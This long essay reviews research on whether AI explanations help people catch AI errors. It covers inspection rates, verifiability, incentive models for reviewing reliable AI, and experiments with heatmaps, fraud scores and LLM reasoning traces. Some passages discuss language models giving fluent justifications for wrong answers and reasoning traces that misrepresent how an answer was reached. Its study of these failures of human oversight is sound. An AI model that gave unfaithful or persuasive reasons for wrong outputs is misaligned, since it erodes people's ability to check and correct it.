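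Some invented figures show how much depends on inspection. Software produces 10,000 results, of which 200 are wrong. The user corrects 90% of the errors she detects. Without explanations, she detects 60% of the wrong results she inspects. With explanations, she detects 80%, which would be a large improvement.

| | Errors corrected without explanations | Errors corrected with explanations | Gain |
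|---|---|---|---|
| She inspects all 10,000 results | 108 | 144 | 36 |
| She inspects a random tenth | 10.8 | 14.4 | 3.6 |

The number of corrected errors is 200 times the inspection rate, times the detection rate, times 90%. If she inspects a tenth of the results, she gets only a tenth of the benefit of a better explanation. She would correct 21.6 errors by inspecting a fifth of the results without explanations, which is more than the 14.4 she corrects by inspecting a tenth with explanations.

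Inspecting everything also introduces errors, because she will reject some correct results. If she wrongly changes 2% of the 9,800 correct results, she adds 196 errors, which is more than the 144 she corrects with the help of explanations. Her review then raises the number of errors in the batch from 200 to 252. It reduces the number only if she wrongly changes fewer than about 1.5% of the correct results. An explanation that halved her false overrides, from 2% to 1%, would prevent 98 errors, compared with the 36 additional errors she corrects through better detection. Like accuracy, though, this count weights all errors equally.

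The table assumes that explanations change how well the user judges a result but not how many results she looks at. Several of the objections to the argument dispute this assumption.

### Explanations that show what to correct

Explanations can sometimes help with more than detection. Suppose the software rejects an applicant and gives the reason "two years of experience, five required", but the manager sees seven years in the file. The manager now knows that the result is wrong, which entry the software misread and what the entry should be. Without the reason, she would have had to compare the whole file with the requirements.

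This help matters more when the result is open-ended. If the software drafts a salary offer and lists the steps of the calculation, the manager can change the wrong step and keep the rest. The help matters less when the software chooses between "invite" and "decline", because once she notices that one answer is wrong, she knows the right one.

An explanation can also reveal an error without helping the user correct it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) discusses software that looks for a way through a maze and draws its route as the explanation. If the route crosses a wall, the user knows that it is invalid, but she doesn't know whether another route exists and has to search for one from the beginning.

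Explanations seldom make a missed error less harmful, but they can when they reach someone other than the user. If the rejection letter gives the reason, the applicant, who knows her own career better than the manager does, can write back to say that she does have the certificate. The company may then correct an error that nobody in its hiring department noticed. This works because a second person is checking the decision, not because the user has become better at checking.

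The claim that explanations affect only detection is therefore too strong, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Correcting a hiring decision is already easy, so explanations could be enough by themselves if they reliably led the manager to notice wrong rejections in time. The argument depends mainly on the claim that explanations can't make up for too little inspection or poor judgement.

### Making a check cheap enough to do

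Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) challenge that claim most directly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They start from the idea that people weigh the effort of checking a result against the benefit. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, it gives people little reason to check. This may be why explanations failed to help in some earlier experiments. In one, people judged the nutritional content of a meal from a photograph, and the explanation listed the ingredients with their values. Adding those up was about as much work as making the estimate.

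The researchers tested this idea in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, usually the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could notice the error.

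In the first study, the mazes were grids of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The highlighted route made no clear difference to overreliance in the small and medium mazes. In the largest ones, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggested exit. Their overall accuracy was also higher, though the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. These results fit the theory, because a small maze takes little effort to solve, while in a large one it is far easier to follow a line than to search for a way out.

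The second study gave people the same route in words, such as "left, up, right, up", which they had to translate into moves on the maze. People accepted more wrong suggestions with the written route than with the highlighted one, in both medium and large mazes, and did no better than people without any explanation. The two explanations contained the same information, but the written one took more work to use.

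In the fourth study, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. The fifth study measured how much participants valued an explanation by having them choose between solving a maze with only the suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with the route as well for fewer credits. They gave up about 17 more credits for the highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

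These studies are good evidence that an explanation can lead people to check more. Participants were free to ignore the highlighted route, and they seem to have followed it when it saved them enough work, although this is an inference from the share of wrong suggestions they accepted.

But the participants weren't out of the loop as the hiring manager might be after several months. The AI was wrong in one maze out of five. During training, participants had solved mazes by themselves, seen the AI make mistakes and received immediate feedback. They had no other work to do, and the session took about 20 minutes. The explanations were also ideal, since they revealed every error to anyone who followed them. The researchers list this as a limitation, along with the low stakes and some participants' enjoyment of the mazes. Their theory also suggests that people will check less when errors are rare,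 because each check is then less likely to benefit them.

### Which explanations can a user verify?

Fok and Weld generalize from the difference between easy and difficult checks, arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the result. They compare this to a class of problems in computer science for which finding a solution probably takes a very long time but confirming one is quick. Similarly, a person may take a long time to find a route through a large maze but can quickly check a route they are given.

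The format of an explanation doesn't determine whether a user can verify the result. If software answers a factual question and highlights a sentence in a trusted source, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If it instead classifies a product review as positive and highlights the words that most influenced the classification, the reader can't confirm the result from those words alone, because the review as a whole may be negative even when the highlights are accurate.

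Whether an explanation helps also depends on the question. If the manager of a maze asks for the nearest of three exits, a valid route to one exit doesn't show that this exit is the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that people would benefit only if they saw the shortest routes to all three exits, though they haven't tested this. Similarly, a hiring manager who has to pick the best of several applicants can't tell from an accurate list of one applicant's merits whether another applicant has more.

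A hiring manager can confirm "the certificate is on page 3" in seconds. Checking "the file contains no certificate" takes longer, because she has to look through the whole file, and she may miss a certificate with an unfamiliar name. "Limited leadership potential" gives her nothing definite to look for. A wrong rejection is more likely to come with a reason like the last two, which claim that something is missing, than with one that points to a page.

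Fok and Weld describe two more ways explanations mislead. The software can be wrong for a plausible reason, so the explanation gives no sign of the error. It can also be right for a bad reason, and the user may then reject a correct result. Even if she doesn't, she has to solve the problem herself, so the explanation has saved her no time.

They conclude that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether the explanation faithfully describes how the software reached its result. A reason invented afterwards is good enough if it lets the user confirm the answer. This seems right for the certificate on page 3. Bainbridge's requirement that operators be able to follow the computer's method still matters when the user cannot confirm the answer and has to judge the method instead, or when she wants to predict where the software will fail next.

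To support their claim, Fok and Weld list published experiments on explanations and note which ones let people verify the AI's answer. Explanations clearly helped people and AI working together only in the experiments that allowed this. But the researchers classified the experiments after the results were known, so the list illustrates their theory rather than testing it. In the maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues came closer to a test by varying how much effort checking took.

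Even if explanations can't restore a user's lost judgement, they may not need to, because they can reduce the skill required to verify a result. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, and a manager who hasn't assessed an applicant for two years can still find a certificate on page 3. This doesn't work for every check, because people can only verify a result if they know what a correct one looks like, as Fok and Weld point out. If the reason given is that a foreign diploma "does not meet the required level", a manager who no longer knows the foreign system can easily find the diploma but may be unable to judge it.

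### When it is reasonable not to check

A low inspection rate, which the argument has so far treated as a failing, may be reasonable because checking takes time and effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a user who can either accept the AI's advice or solve the problem herself. She may rationally accept the advice even if she is more likely than the AI to be right. If she would be right 97% of the time and the AI 95%, solving the problem herself raises her chance of being right by two percentage points, which she may not consider worth half an hour.

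Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, she should follow the AI. If the AI turns out to be wrong, researchers who count every accepted error as overreliance would record a failure, even though she used the best strategy available. Fok and Weld would prefer to judge her strategy by what she could have expected at the time.

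That is a fair way to judge the user, but it doesn't help with the error. The hiring manager answers for wrong rejections even if it was sensible not to look for them. Whether it was sensible also depends on whose costs she considers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 2% of results are wrong, and that a check takes 50 cents' worth of her effort and catches 80% of errors. Each check then has a 1.6% chance of preventing an error. If an error costs $20, a check prevents 32 cents of damage on average, which is less than the effort is worth, so nobody should want her to do it. If an error costs $10,000, a check prevents $160 of damage on average. The company and the applicant should then want her to check every result, but she gains from checking only if the company rewards her.

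Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School studied what such a reward would cost. They found that as AI becomes more reliable, an employer has to pay more to keep people checking it. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls this a "human-AI contracting paradox". Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, restate the result in a more general model.

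The reasoning is easiest to follow if the worker simply chooses whether to check. The AI is wrong with probability p, and a check catches an error with probability q. Without a check, the final result is right with probability 1 − p. With a check, it is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q), which is higher by p × q. If the employer pays a reward R for every correct result, checking earns the worker an extra R × p × q on average. When a check costs her an effort worth c, she will do it only if

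R ≥ c / (p × q)

With the figures above, the reward has to be at least $31.25 for each correct result. If the AI improves until only 0.2% of its results are wrong, the minimum rises to $312.50. The worker receives nearly all of this money for results that were right before she looked at them.

Yin and colleagues prove that when pay depends linearly on accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, even if the employer pays only for a random sample of results that it checks. For more elaborate rules, such as a bonus for high accuracy over a whole batch, they prove that the payment must still rise without limit as the error rate approaches zero, though the minimum growth is slower. The employer can avoid this by planting known errors and rewarding workers who catch them, because the reward then doesn't depend on how often the AI fails by itself.

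The model assumes that workers care only about money and effort, and that they know the AI's error rate exactly. At worst, these workers aren't paid, whereas a pharmacist who misses a fatal dose may lose her licence and will probably never forget it. Wharton's summary says that professional norms alone are not enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails. A model without professional norms can't establish that, though it may be true. Real workers may also misjudge how good the AI is, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds this misjudgment to a similar model.

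Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, develops a model in which a more accurate algorithm can be a worse partner because the person using it tries less hard. Some apparent complacency may therefore be a reasonable response to an employer who pays for speed.

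Explanations can help by lowering the cost of a check. If a verifiable reason reduces it from 50 cents to 5, the necessary reward falls from $31.25 to about $3. Cachon similarly says in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve outcomes. But if the software's error rate then falls to a tenth, the necessary reward is back at $31.25. Every improvement in the software makes checking less rewarding, and a better explanation lowers the cost of checking only once.

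Volume has a similar effect. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that people can properly review V results that take L minutes each only if V × L is no more than the time they have. A manager with 100 hours can give three minutes to each of 2,000 applications. If 4,000 arrive, perhaps because applicants now write them with AI, she must skip half or give each one 90 seconds. An explanation that halved the time a proper check takes would let her review all 4,000. In Naito's model, if reviewers' capacity is fixed and the workload grows by 30% a year, halving the checking time delays overload by 2.6 years. He hasn't fitted the model to data from any institution, so this figure illustrates the mechanism and isn't a forecast.

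Naito also points out that an institution's records include only the errors it detects, so the software can appear to have improved when reviewing has only become less thorough.

### Is the conclusion true by definition?

A critic could say that the argument proves nothing. If "out of the loop" means that a user doesn't read what is on her screen, then nothing on the screen can help her, whether it is an explanation, a confidence score or a warning. And if an explanation gets her to read, she is no longer out of the loop, so she isn't a counterexample.

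The objection is correct about an approver who clicks through batches of fifty without opening anything, since he can't benefit from explanations he doesn't read. It doesn't apply to the passive supervisors Zhang and colleagues have in mind, because they may be motivated and read every explanation.

The argument avoids the problem if it describes users by their history instead of their current behaviour. An experiment could then test the conclusion on people who have supervised reliable software for several months without doing the task themselves. Researchers would give half of them explanations, and compare how many results each group inspects and how many of the wrong ones it recognises. The conclusion would be false if the group with explanations inspected so many more results, or judged them so much better, that few serious errors remained. The maze studies suggest that such an effect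 is possible, but they don't show how large it would be after months of good results.

### Explanations that work as alarms

An explanation could also alert a user who isn't checking for errors, if it looks normal when the result is right and strange when the result is wrong. Fok and Weld mention an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights something outside the lung. A doctor doesn't have to follow the AI's reasoning to see that something is wrong.

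Vasconcelos and colleagues tried an extreme version in their third study, which was exploratory. When the AI's route went through a wall, the rest of the route turned blue. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. Another 16 people saw a route that stopped at the wall, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw no route. The groups were too small for the exact figure of zero to mean much, but the result makes it hard to believe that people are bound to accept wrong answers.

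Such an alarm could change the result of the earlier calculation. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of the 200 wrong results and 5% of the 9,800 correct ones come with a visibly strange explanation. If the user inspects only the strange cases, she checks 610 results, of which 120 are wrong. If she detects 80% of these errors and corrects 90% of those she detects, she corrects about 86. By inspecting a random thousand results, she would have corrected about 14. She corrects about six times as many errors with less work, so explanations that behaved like this could make up for a low inspection rate.

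Explanations that do this are hard to find. In the maze study, the line could turn blue only because the software had the information that it crossed a wall. A real system with that information could reject the route and search for another before the user saw anything. The remaining errors would be those the software couldn't detect, and many would probably come with normal-looking explanations. Fok and Weld also think that explanations that clearly reveal an error are rare in practice.

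An alarm also changes how people treat the cases in which it doesn't sound, as happened with the crew in the Detroit crash. In the calculation above, 80 of the 200 wrong results have explanations that look normal, and a user who has learned to open only results with strange explanations will never see those 80.

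## Do explanations of predictions help attentive readers find errors?

Explanations can't help an approver who doesn't read them, but most experiments on explainable AI study how much they help people who do. Participants see one case at a time with the AI's prediction and must give their own answer before the next case appears, so nearly everyone inspects every output. Sessions last minutes instead of months, and the AI is wrong often enough for each participant to see several errors. Researchers also remove people who don't take part properly. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, excluded factory workers who approved every product. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, discarded people who gave the same answer to every review. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of explanations,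 but they remove people who behaved just like the approver who doesn't read them.

The results therefore give a rough upper limit on how much explanations can help people detect errors. That limit may be too low where the participants were online workers with little at stake, since an experienced recruiter might benefit more from the same explanation.

Haag's (2026) meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 such studies from 27 articles. In every study, people sorted cases into categories with a known right answer. The explanations were feature attributions, similar cases or counterfactuals. Haag expressed each result as a standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation among participants.

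| People with AI and explanations, compared with | Participants | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no support | about 4,600 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with AI but no explanations | about 7,700 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The first effect is moderate, but it includes everything the AI's predictions contribute. The second, which isolates the explanations, is tiny. In one of the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of five or six percentage points. In that experiment, an effect of 0.09 would be half a percentage point, or one more correct answer in about 200.

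Individual results varied more than chance would explain. In the second comparison, most of this excess came from five outlying results, and removing them left the average at 0.10. Study quality mattered more. Studies with a low risk of bias had an average effect of 0.05, indistinguishable from zero, while those with a high risk averaged 0.28. Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07 and its confidence interval included zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag could not test whether the AI's accuracy made a difference, because most studies didn't report the necessary figures or were too similar.

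The meta-analysis also measures only accuracy, so an average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they make people accept more outputs, both right and wrong. Telling these apart requires looking at individual experiments.

### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

Senoner and colleagues found a clear benefit from explanations for factory workers and radiologists. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland in 2021, 48 workers each judged 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with a picture of a faultless board for comparison. An AI gave each board a quality score from 0 to 100. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of where the AI located a possible defect. In early 2024, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed one, under the same two conditions.

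The AI's detection rates imply that it was wrong about five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. The table shows how often participants overruled the AI. The values of d′, which measures how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones, are approximations calculated from the group averages.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
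|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs overruled | 6.5% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| d′ | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Factory workers with heatmaps were better at both accepting the AI's correct results and catching its wrong ones, and they took no longer, at about five seconds a board. Most of the benefit came from accepting correct results. Workers with heatmaps wrongly overruled about 3 of the AI's 195 correct results, compared with about 13 for workers without them. They caught an average of 4.8 of the five wrong results, compared with 4.3.

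Heatmaps also made the radiologists more accurate overall, but did not help them find the AI's errors. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled fewer of the wrong outputs than colleagues without them, though the researchers report no significance test for this difference. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions. Heatmaps hardly changed the radiologists' ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones (d′), but made them readier to accept the AI's outputs, moving their threshold from about −0.2 to −0.45. This raised their accuracy because the AI was right about nine X-rays in ten. Senoner and colleagues attribute the improvement to people following correct predictions more often and overruling wrong ones more often, but only the factory workers overruled wrong ones more often.

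### Fraud and faces

Professional experience doesn't guarantee that explanations will help. For *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues worked with a large online retailer whose model scores each purchase for fraud risk. The retailer automatically approves most purchases and declines the riskiest, so its analysts mainly see the doubtful cases in between. In a 2021 experiment by Jesus and colleagues, three of these analysts had made more accurate decisions with explanations.

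In their own study, published at the AAAI conference in 2024, Amarasinghe and colleagues used the same three analysts but made the task more like the analysts' usual work. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, whereas Jesus and colleagues had selected cases so that half were fraudulent. They also let analysts pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague. The analysts reviewed 500 purchases in each condition, up from 200 or 300.

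The researchers measured the money lost to wrong decisions as well as the number of wrong decisions. If an analyst blocks a legitimate purchase worth v, the expected loss is (β + δλ) × v, where β is the chance of losing the sale, δ is the chance of losing the customer, and λ is the customer's future spending as a multiple of v. With the researchers' values of 0.5, 0.1 and 3, the loss is 0.8v. They set the loss from approving a fraudulent purchase at 3v. The total loss divided by the revenue from perfect decisions is the share of revenue lost to the analysts' mistakes.

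With the risk score alone, that share was 8.9%. With explanations that listed the six features that most influenced the score, it was between 9.7% and 11.6%, depending on the explanation method. Analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with explanations. None of these differences was statistically significant, but each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Two of the three methods slowed analysts by about 14 and 16 seconds, from an average of 51. Analysts nonetheless said more often that they were sure of their decisions. When the researchers replaced the explanations with irrelevant details, such as the last digits of an internet address, the analysts' decisions were about as good.

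Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so it's unclear which change reversed the earlier result. Measuring results in money isn't the whole reason, since explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy either. The analysts also completed the main conditions in a fixed order, with explanations last. Practice should have improved their performance with explanations, though fatigue could have reduced it.

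An older, larger experiment found much the same. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 online participants to guess people's ages from photographs. Participants who saw an AI's estimate were off by 8.4 years on average. Those who also saw a heatmap of the parts of the face that most influenced the estimate were off by 8.0 years, which was not a significant improvement. Another group saw no heatmap, but was shown a small cartoon robot representing the AI and told that it was called Pat and wasn't perfect. This group was also off by 8.0 years.

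Some participants saw heatmaps that should have looked suspicious. One kind came from a model that had learned to judge age partly from the background. The other was random and marked areas away from the face. Neither significantly reduced how closely people followed the AI's estimates. People rated the random heatmaps 4.7 out of 7 for being easy to understand and seeming reasonable, compared with 5.4 for the genuine ones. One participant noticed that the AI had recognised the face poorly but accepted its estimates because the ages sounded about right.

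That participant had a point. The estimates came from the same good model in every condition, so a strange heatmap didn't mean that the estimate beside it was worse. The experiment shows that people don't automatically treat a strange explanation as a warning, but it doesn't show that they miss errors when a strange explanation reveals them.

### More agreement, right or wrong

Bansal and colleagues found that explanations could make people worse at handling the AI's errors. They tested 1,626 online participants on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering multiple-choice logic questions from the American law-school admission test. They picked cases so that the AI was about as accurate as an unaided person, which meant it was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

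The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence score. Other participants also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that had influenced the AI. For logic questions, no software could produce reasonable explanations at the time, so one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each answer with the help of a test-preparation book. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right, and earned a bonus that they couldn't get by simply agreeing with the AI.

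Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any task. An explanation of the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but made them less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. This pattern is consistent with explanations making people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right.

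Book reviews were an exception. For these, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found the AI's mistakes on these reviews easy to spot. After seeing a few, participants may have learned to rely on the AI less, and more of them said they had ignored it. If so, explanations mislead people mainly about errors that are hard to recognise without them, which are also the errors people most need help with.

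The researchers tried to prevent the harm by explaining the AI's second choice as well as its first when its confidence was low. In a review, for example, participants saw both the most positive and the most negative words highlighted. People then agreed less with the uncertain answers, as intended, but their accuracy didn't significantly improve, because a reader who doubts an answer still has to work out the right one. Having a person choose the highlights didn't help accuracy either. In the beer task, participants who saw such highlights, with both sides shown when confidence was low, were no more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence, although more of them found the AI's help useful (70% compared with 57%).

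### A transparent model and an odd apartment

A heatmap only partly explains how a complex model works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when people can see the whole calculation. Over four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated what apartments in New York had sold for. A simple formula predicted each price by adding a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its result. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions for ordinary apartments.

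People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature version's result, even though following them would have made their answers more accurate.

The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom and did not include the number of bedrooms, so it predicted far too high a price. People who could see the formula, and therefore the source of the mistake, deviated less from this prediction than people who couldn't. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with prices scaled down to the American median.

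Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload, which they think made people overlook the odd combination of rooms. Two later experiments support this explanation. In one, people estimated all the prices themselves before they learned about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than before. In the other, a notice pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between people with and without the formula essentially disappeared. The group with the eight-feature formula, who had the most to read, also made the least accurate estimates of ordinary apartments.

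This evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred overload from people's answers and didn't measure what they looked at. The notice also told participants where the problem was, which a hiring manager can't expect from her software. But she could make a similar mistake if she read eight criteria with points for each, confirmed that the points add up to the total, and didn't notice that the applicant's ten years of experience were in a different profession.

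### Better than the person, the prediction or the AI

Reports that explanations "improve decisions" may be comparing people who see explained predictions with people working alone, with people who see the same predictions without explanations, or with the AI alone. Only the second comparison shows whether the explanations add anything. In this table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective or diseased cases judged correctly and the share of sound or healthy cases judged correctly.

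| Task and measure | Person alone | With AI | With AI and explanation | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards, balanced accuracy | not tested | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Chest X-rays, balanced accuracy | not tested | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Card fraud, accuracy | 76.6% | 82.2% | 80.9–83.2% | not reported |
| Ages, average error | 10.0 years | 8.4 years | 8.0 years | 8.5 years |
| Beer reviews, accuracy | 82% | 89% | 88% | 84% |

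People did better with predictions than alone in all three tasks where this was tested, though the fraud analysts' higher accuracy didn't save the retailer an appreciable amount of money. Only the factory workers and radiologists clearly improved further when explanations were added.

The comparison with the AI alone depends on what counts as a mistake. In the beer task, people and AI together did better than either alone, but they did so with confidence scores and no explanation. Radiologists with heatmaps had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI, but they made about ten mistakes in 50 X-rays, while the AI made five. They reported lesions in about ten healthy chests. But on average they missed fewer than one of the seven real lesions, while the AI missed two, so a hospital might well prefer the radiologists.

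Earlier studies often drew conclusions without considering how accurate the AI was on its own. Bansal and colleagues cite an experiment on fake hotel reviews in which people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with explained predictions, while the AI was right 87% of the time. They found the same pattern in every earlier study they tabulated. Explanations had moved people closer to the AI's accuracy, but using the AI alone would have been more accurate.

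### Could readers verify the answers?

Much of this evidence fits Fok and Weld's theory that explanations help only to the extent that people can use them to verify the result. A heatmap on a circuit board marks a spot that a worker can compare with the same spot on the faultless board. This comparison takes little expertise. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with online workers, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for factory workers. A radiologist looking at a heatmap on an X-ray has no picture of the same chest when healthy to compare it with, and still has to judge whether the marked shadow is a lesion.

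The other explanations gave people even less to check. People can't tell from highlighted wrinkles whether someone is 45 or 55, from six coloured features who is using a credit card, or from a few positive words whether a whole review is positive. With the apartment formula, they could check the addition but not whether the price was right.

The logic questions fit the theory less well. A careful reader can check an argument against the text of the question, but arguments for the AI's wrong answers still made people less accurate. A defender of the theory could reply that a one-sided argument for an answer doesn't let anyone verify that answer. But any explanation that fails to help could then count as unverifiable. Sorting the experiments after their results are known has the same weakness as Fok and Weld's own list. Haag's finding that the type of explanation doesn't matter is compatible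 with the theory, because a heatmap can be easy to verify in one task and useless in another. However, Haag didn't classify the studies this way.

The theory also doesn't explain why people did worse with explanations in the experiments on beer reviews and apartments. If people can't verify an explanation, they should do about as well as they would without one. There must be some other cause, such as the persuasive effect of seeing any reason at all, or information overload.

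### When the AI is rarely wrong

Participants encountered errors much more often than users of a good product would. The AI was wrong about 2.5% of the circuit boards, 10% of the X-rays, 16% of the reviews and 35% of the logic questions. Amarasinghe and colleagues don't report how often the fraud model was right about the doubtful purchases. Estimates of ages and prices can't be sharply divided into right and wrong, but the AI's age estimates were off by 8.5 years on average, and the apartment formula accounted for 82% of the variation in prices. Several of these experiments date from 2018 to 2021, and newer models would do better on some of the tasks. But the researchers often chose the cases to produce a suitable number of errors, so a better model wouldn't necessarily have changed the experiments.

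These experiments can measure error detection only if participants see errors. If the AI had been wrong about one circuit board in 1,000, most workers would have seen no errors among their 200 boards. To show each worker five errors, as the experiment did, the researchers would have needed about 5,000 boards per person, or about seven hours of work at five seconds a board.

People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so the detection rates from these experiments are probably too high for a system that rarely makes them. But if the factory workers' rates stayed the same and 10 of 10,000 boards had wrong results, heatmaps would raise the number of errors caught from 8.6 to 9.7. Nearly all of the benefit would come from workers wrongly overruling fewer correct results, about 140 instead of 650.

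The AI alone would make only 10 mistakes. At these rates, workers with heatmaps would make fewer mistakes than the AI only if the AI were wrong more than about 1.4% of the time. If the AI made one error in 1,000, the workers would spoil about 14 correct results for each error they caught. A manufacturer might accept that to avoid shipping a faulty fire alarm, but probably not to avoid shipping a faulty doorbell.

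## Do the written reasons of language models help readers find errors?

A heatmap on a circuit board marks a spot, and the worker has to decide what it means. A language model can also write out an interpretation. It might write that an applicant last worked in logistics in 2018, that the post requires experience from the past five years, and that she therefore doesn't qualify. The hiring manager can follow this without technical knowledge and check the date in the file.

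A model can justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. For an experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave a model exam questions with answers and told it to explain in up to 250 words why each answer was correct. They used the same instruction for right and wrong answers. A different model had produced the answers, so these explanations couldn't describe how the answers came about. A heatmap, by contrast, is normally calculated from the model that made the prediction.

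A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it could at least describe how the model reached it. But users of the leading commercial models don't usually see the full trace. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary.

### Faithful explanations and useful ones

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes what led the model to its output. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites Turpin and others (2023), who showed that a model's step-by-step explanation can misrepresent the factors that determined its answer. Palod and colleagues cite studies from 2025 that found the reasoning traces of newer models aren't always faithful either. They also cite experiments, all from Kambhampati's own group, in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to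 the correctness of the answer. Readers therefore can't assume that a trace is faithful, but the finding that traces are "not always faithful" doesn't establish how often those in everyday products mislead.

Readers may not notice when an explanation is unfaithful. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Sharma and others in which people who saw one explanation at a time trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with genuine ones.

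An unfaithful explanation can still help a reader find an error. Suppose the hiring software rejects a qualified applicant because it misreads the unusual layout of her CV, and a second model then writes that she was rejected for lacking a driving licence. The licence played no part in the decision, but the manager can open the file, find the licence and reverse the rejection. Faithful explanations don't always help. Suppose the software rejects another applicant because it wrongly ranks his Portuguese diploma below a bachelor's degree, and it reports this reason accurately. A manager who doesn't know Portuguese qualifications will still miss the error.

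These examples support Fok and Weld's view that faithfulness hardly matters for checking a single decision. A long trace, however, may be only loosely related to the answer, in which case finding flaws in the trace, or finding none, doesn't prove whether the answer is right. A reader can be good at spotting flawed reasoning and still accept wrong answers, so it matters whether an experiment measures how well readers detect flawed reasoning or how well they detect wrong answers.

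### Do reasons inform readers or only reassure them?

Palod and colleagues measured whether people rejected wrong answers. They randomly assigned 125 people to five groups of 25. Each person judged the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's answers to eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Four of the answers were correct and four were wrong. The participants had finished secondary school, so they knew the basics, but few could have solved such problems. They received $3, plus 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

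One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a one-sided justification of the kind described above, or arguments both for and against the answer. In the table, d′ again measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | d′ |
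|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60% | 46% | 47% | 0.2 |
| With reasoning trace | 75% | 46% | 42% | 0.6 |
| With summary of trace | 66% | 49% | 44% | 0.4 |
| With one-sided justification | 74% | 42% | 44% | 0.4 |
| With arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 41% | 0.5 |

The paper's accuracy figures can be used to check the second column. Because half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers rejected equals twice the accuracy minus the share of right answers accepted. With arguments for and against, that is 2 × 60.4 − 67.7, or about 53%. The same calculation gives 47% for the answer alone, 45% for the trace and 42% for the one-sided justification. These results differ from the table by at most one percentage point, probably because the paper counts some responses differently in different places.

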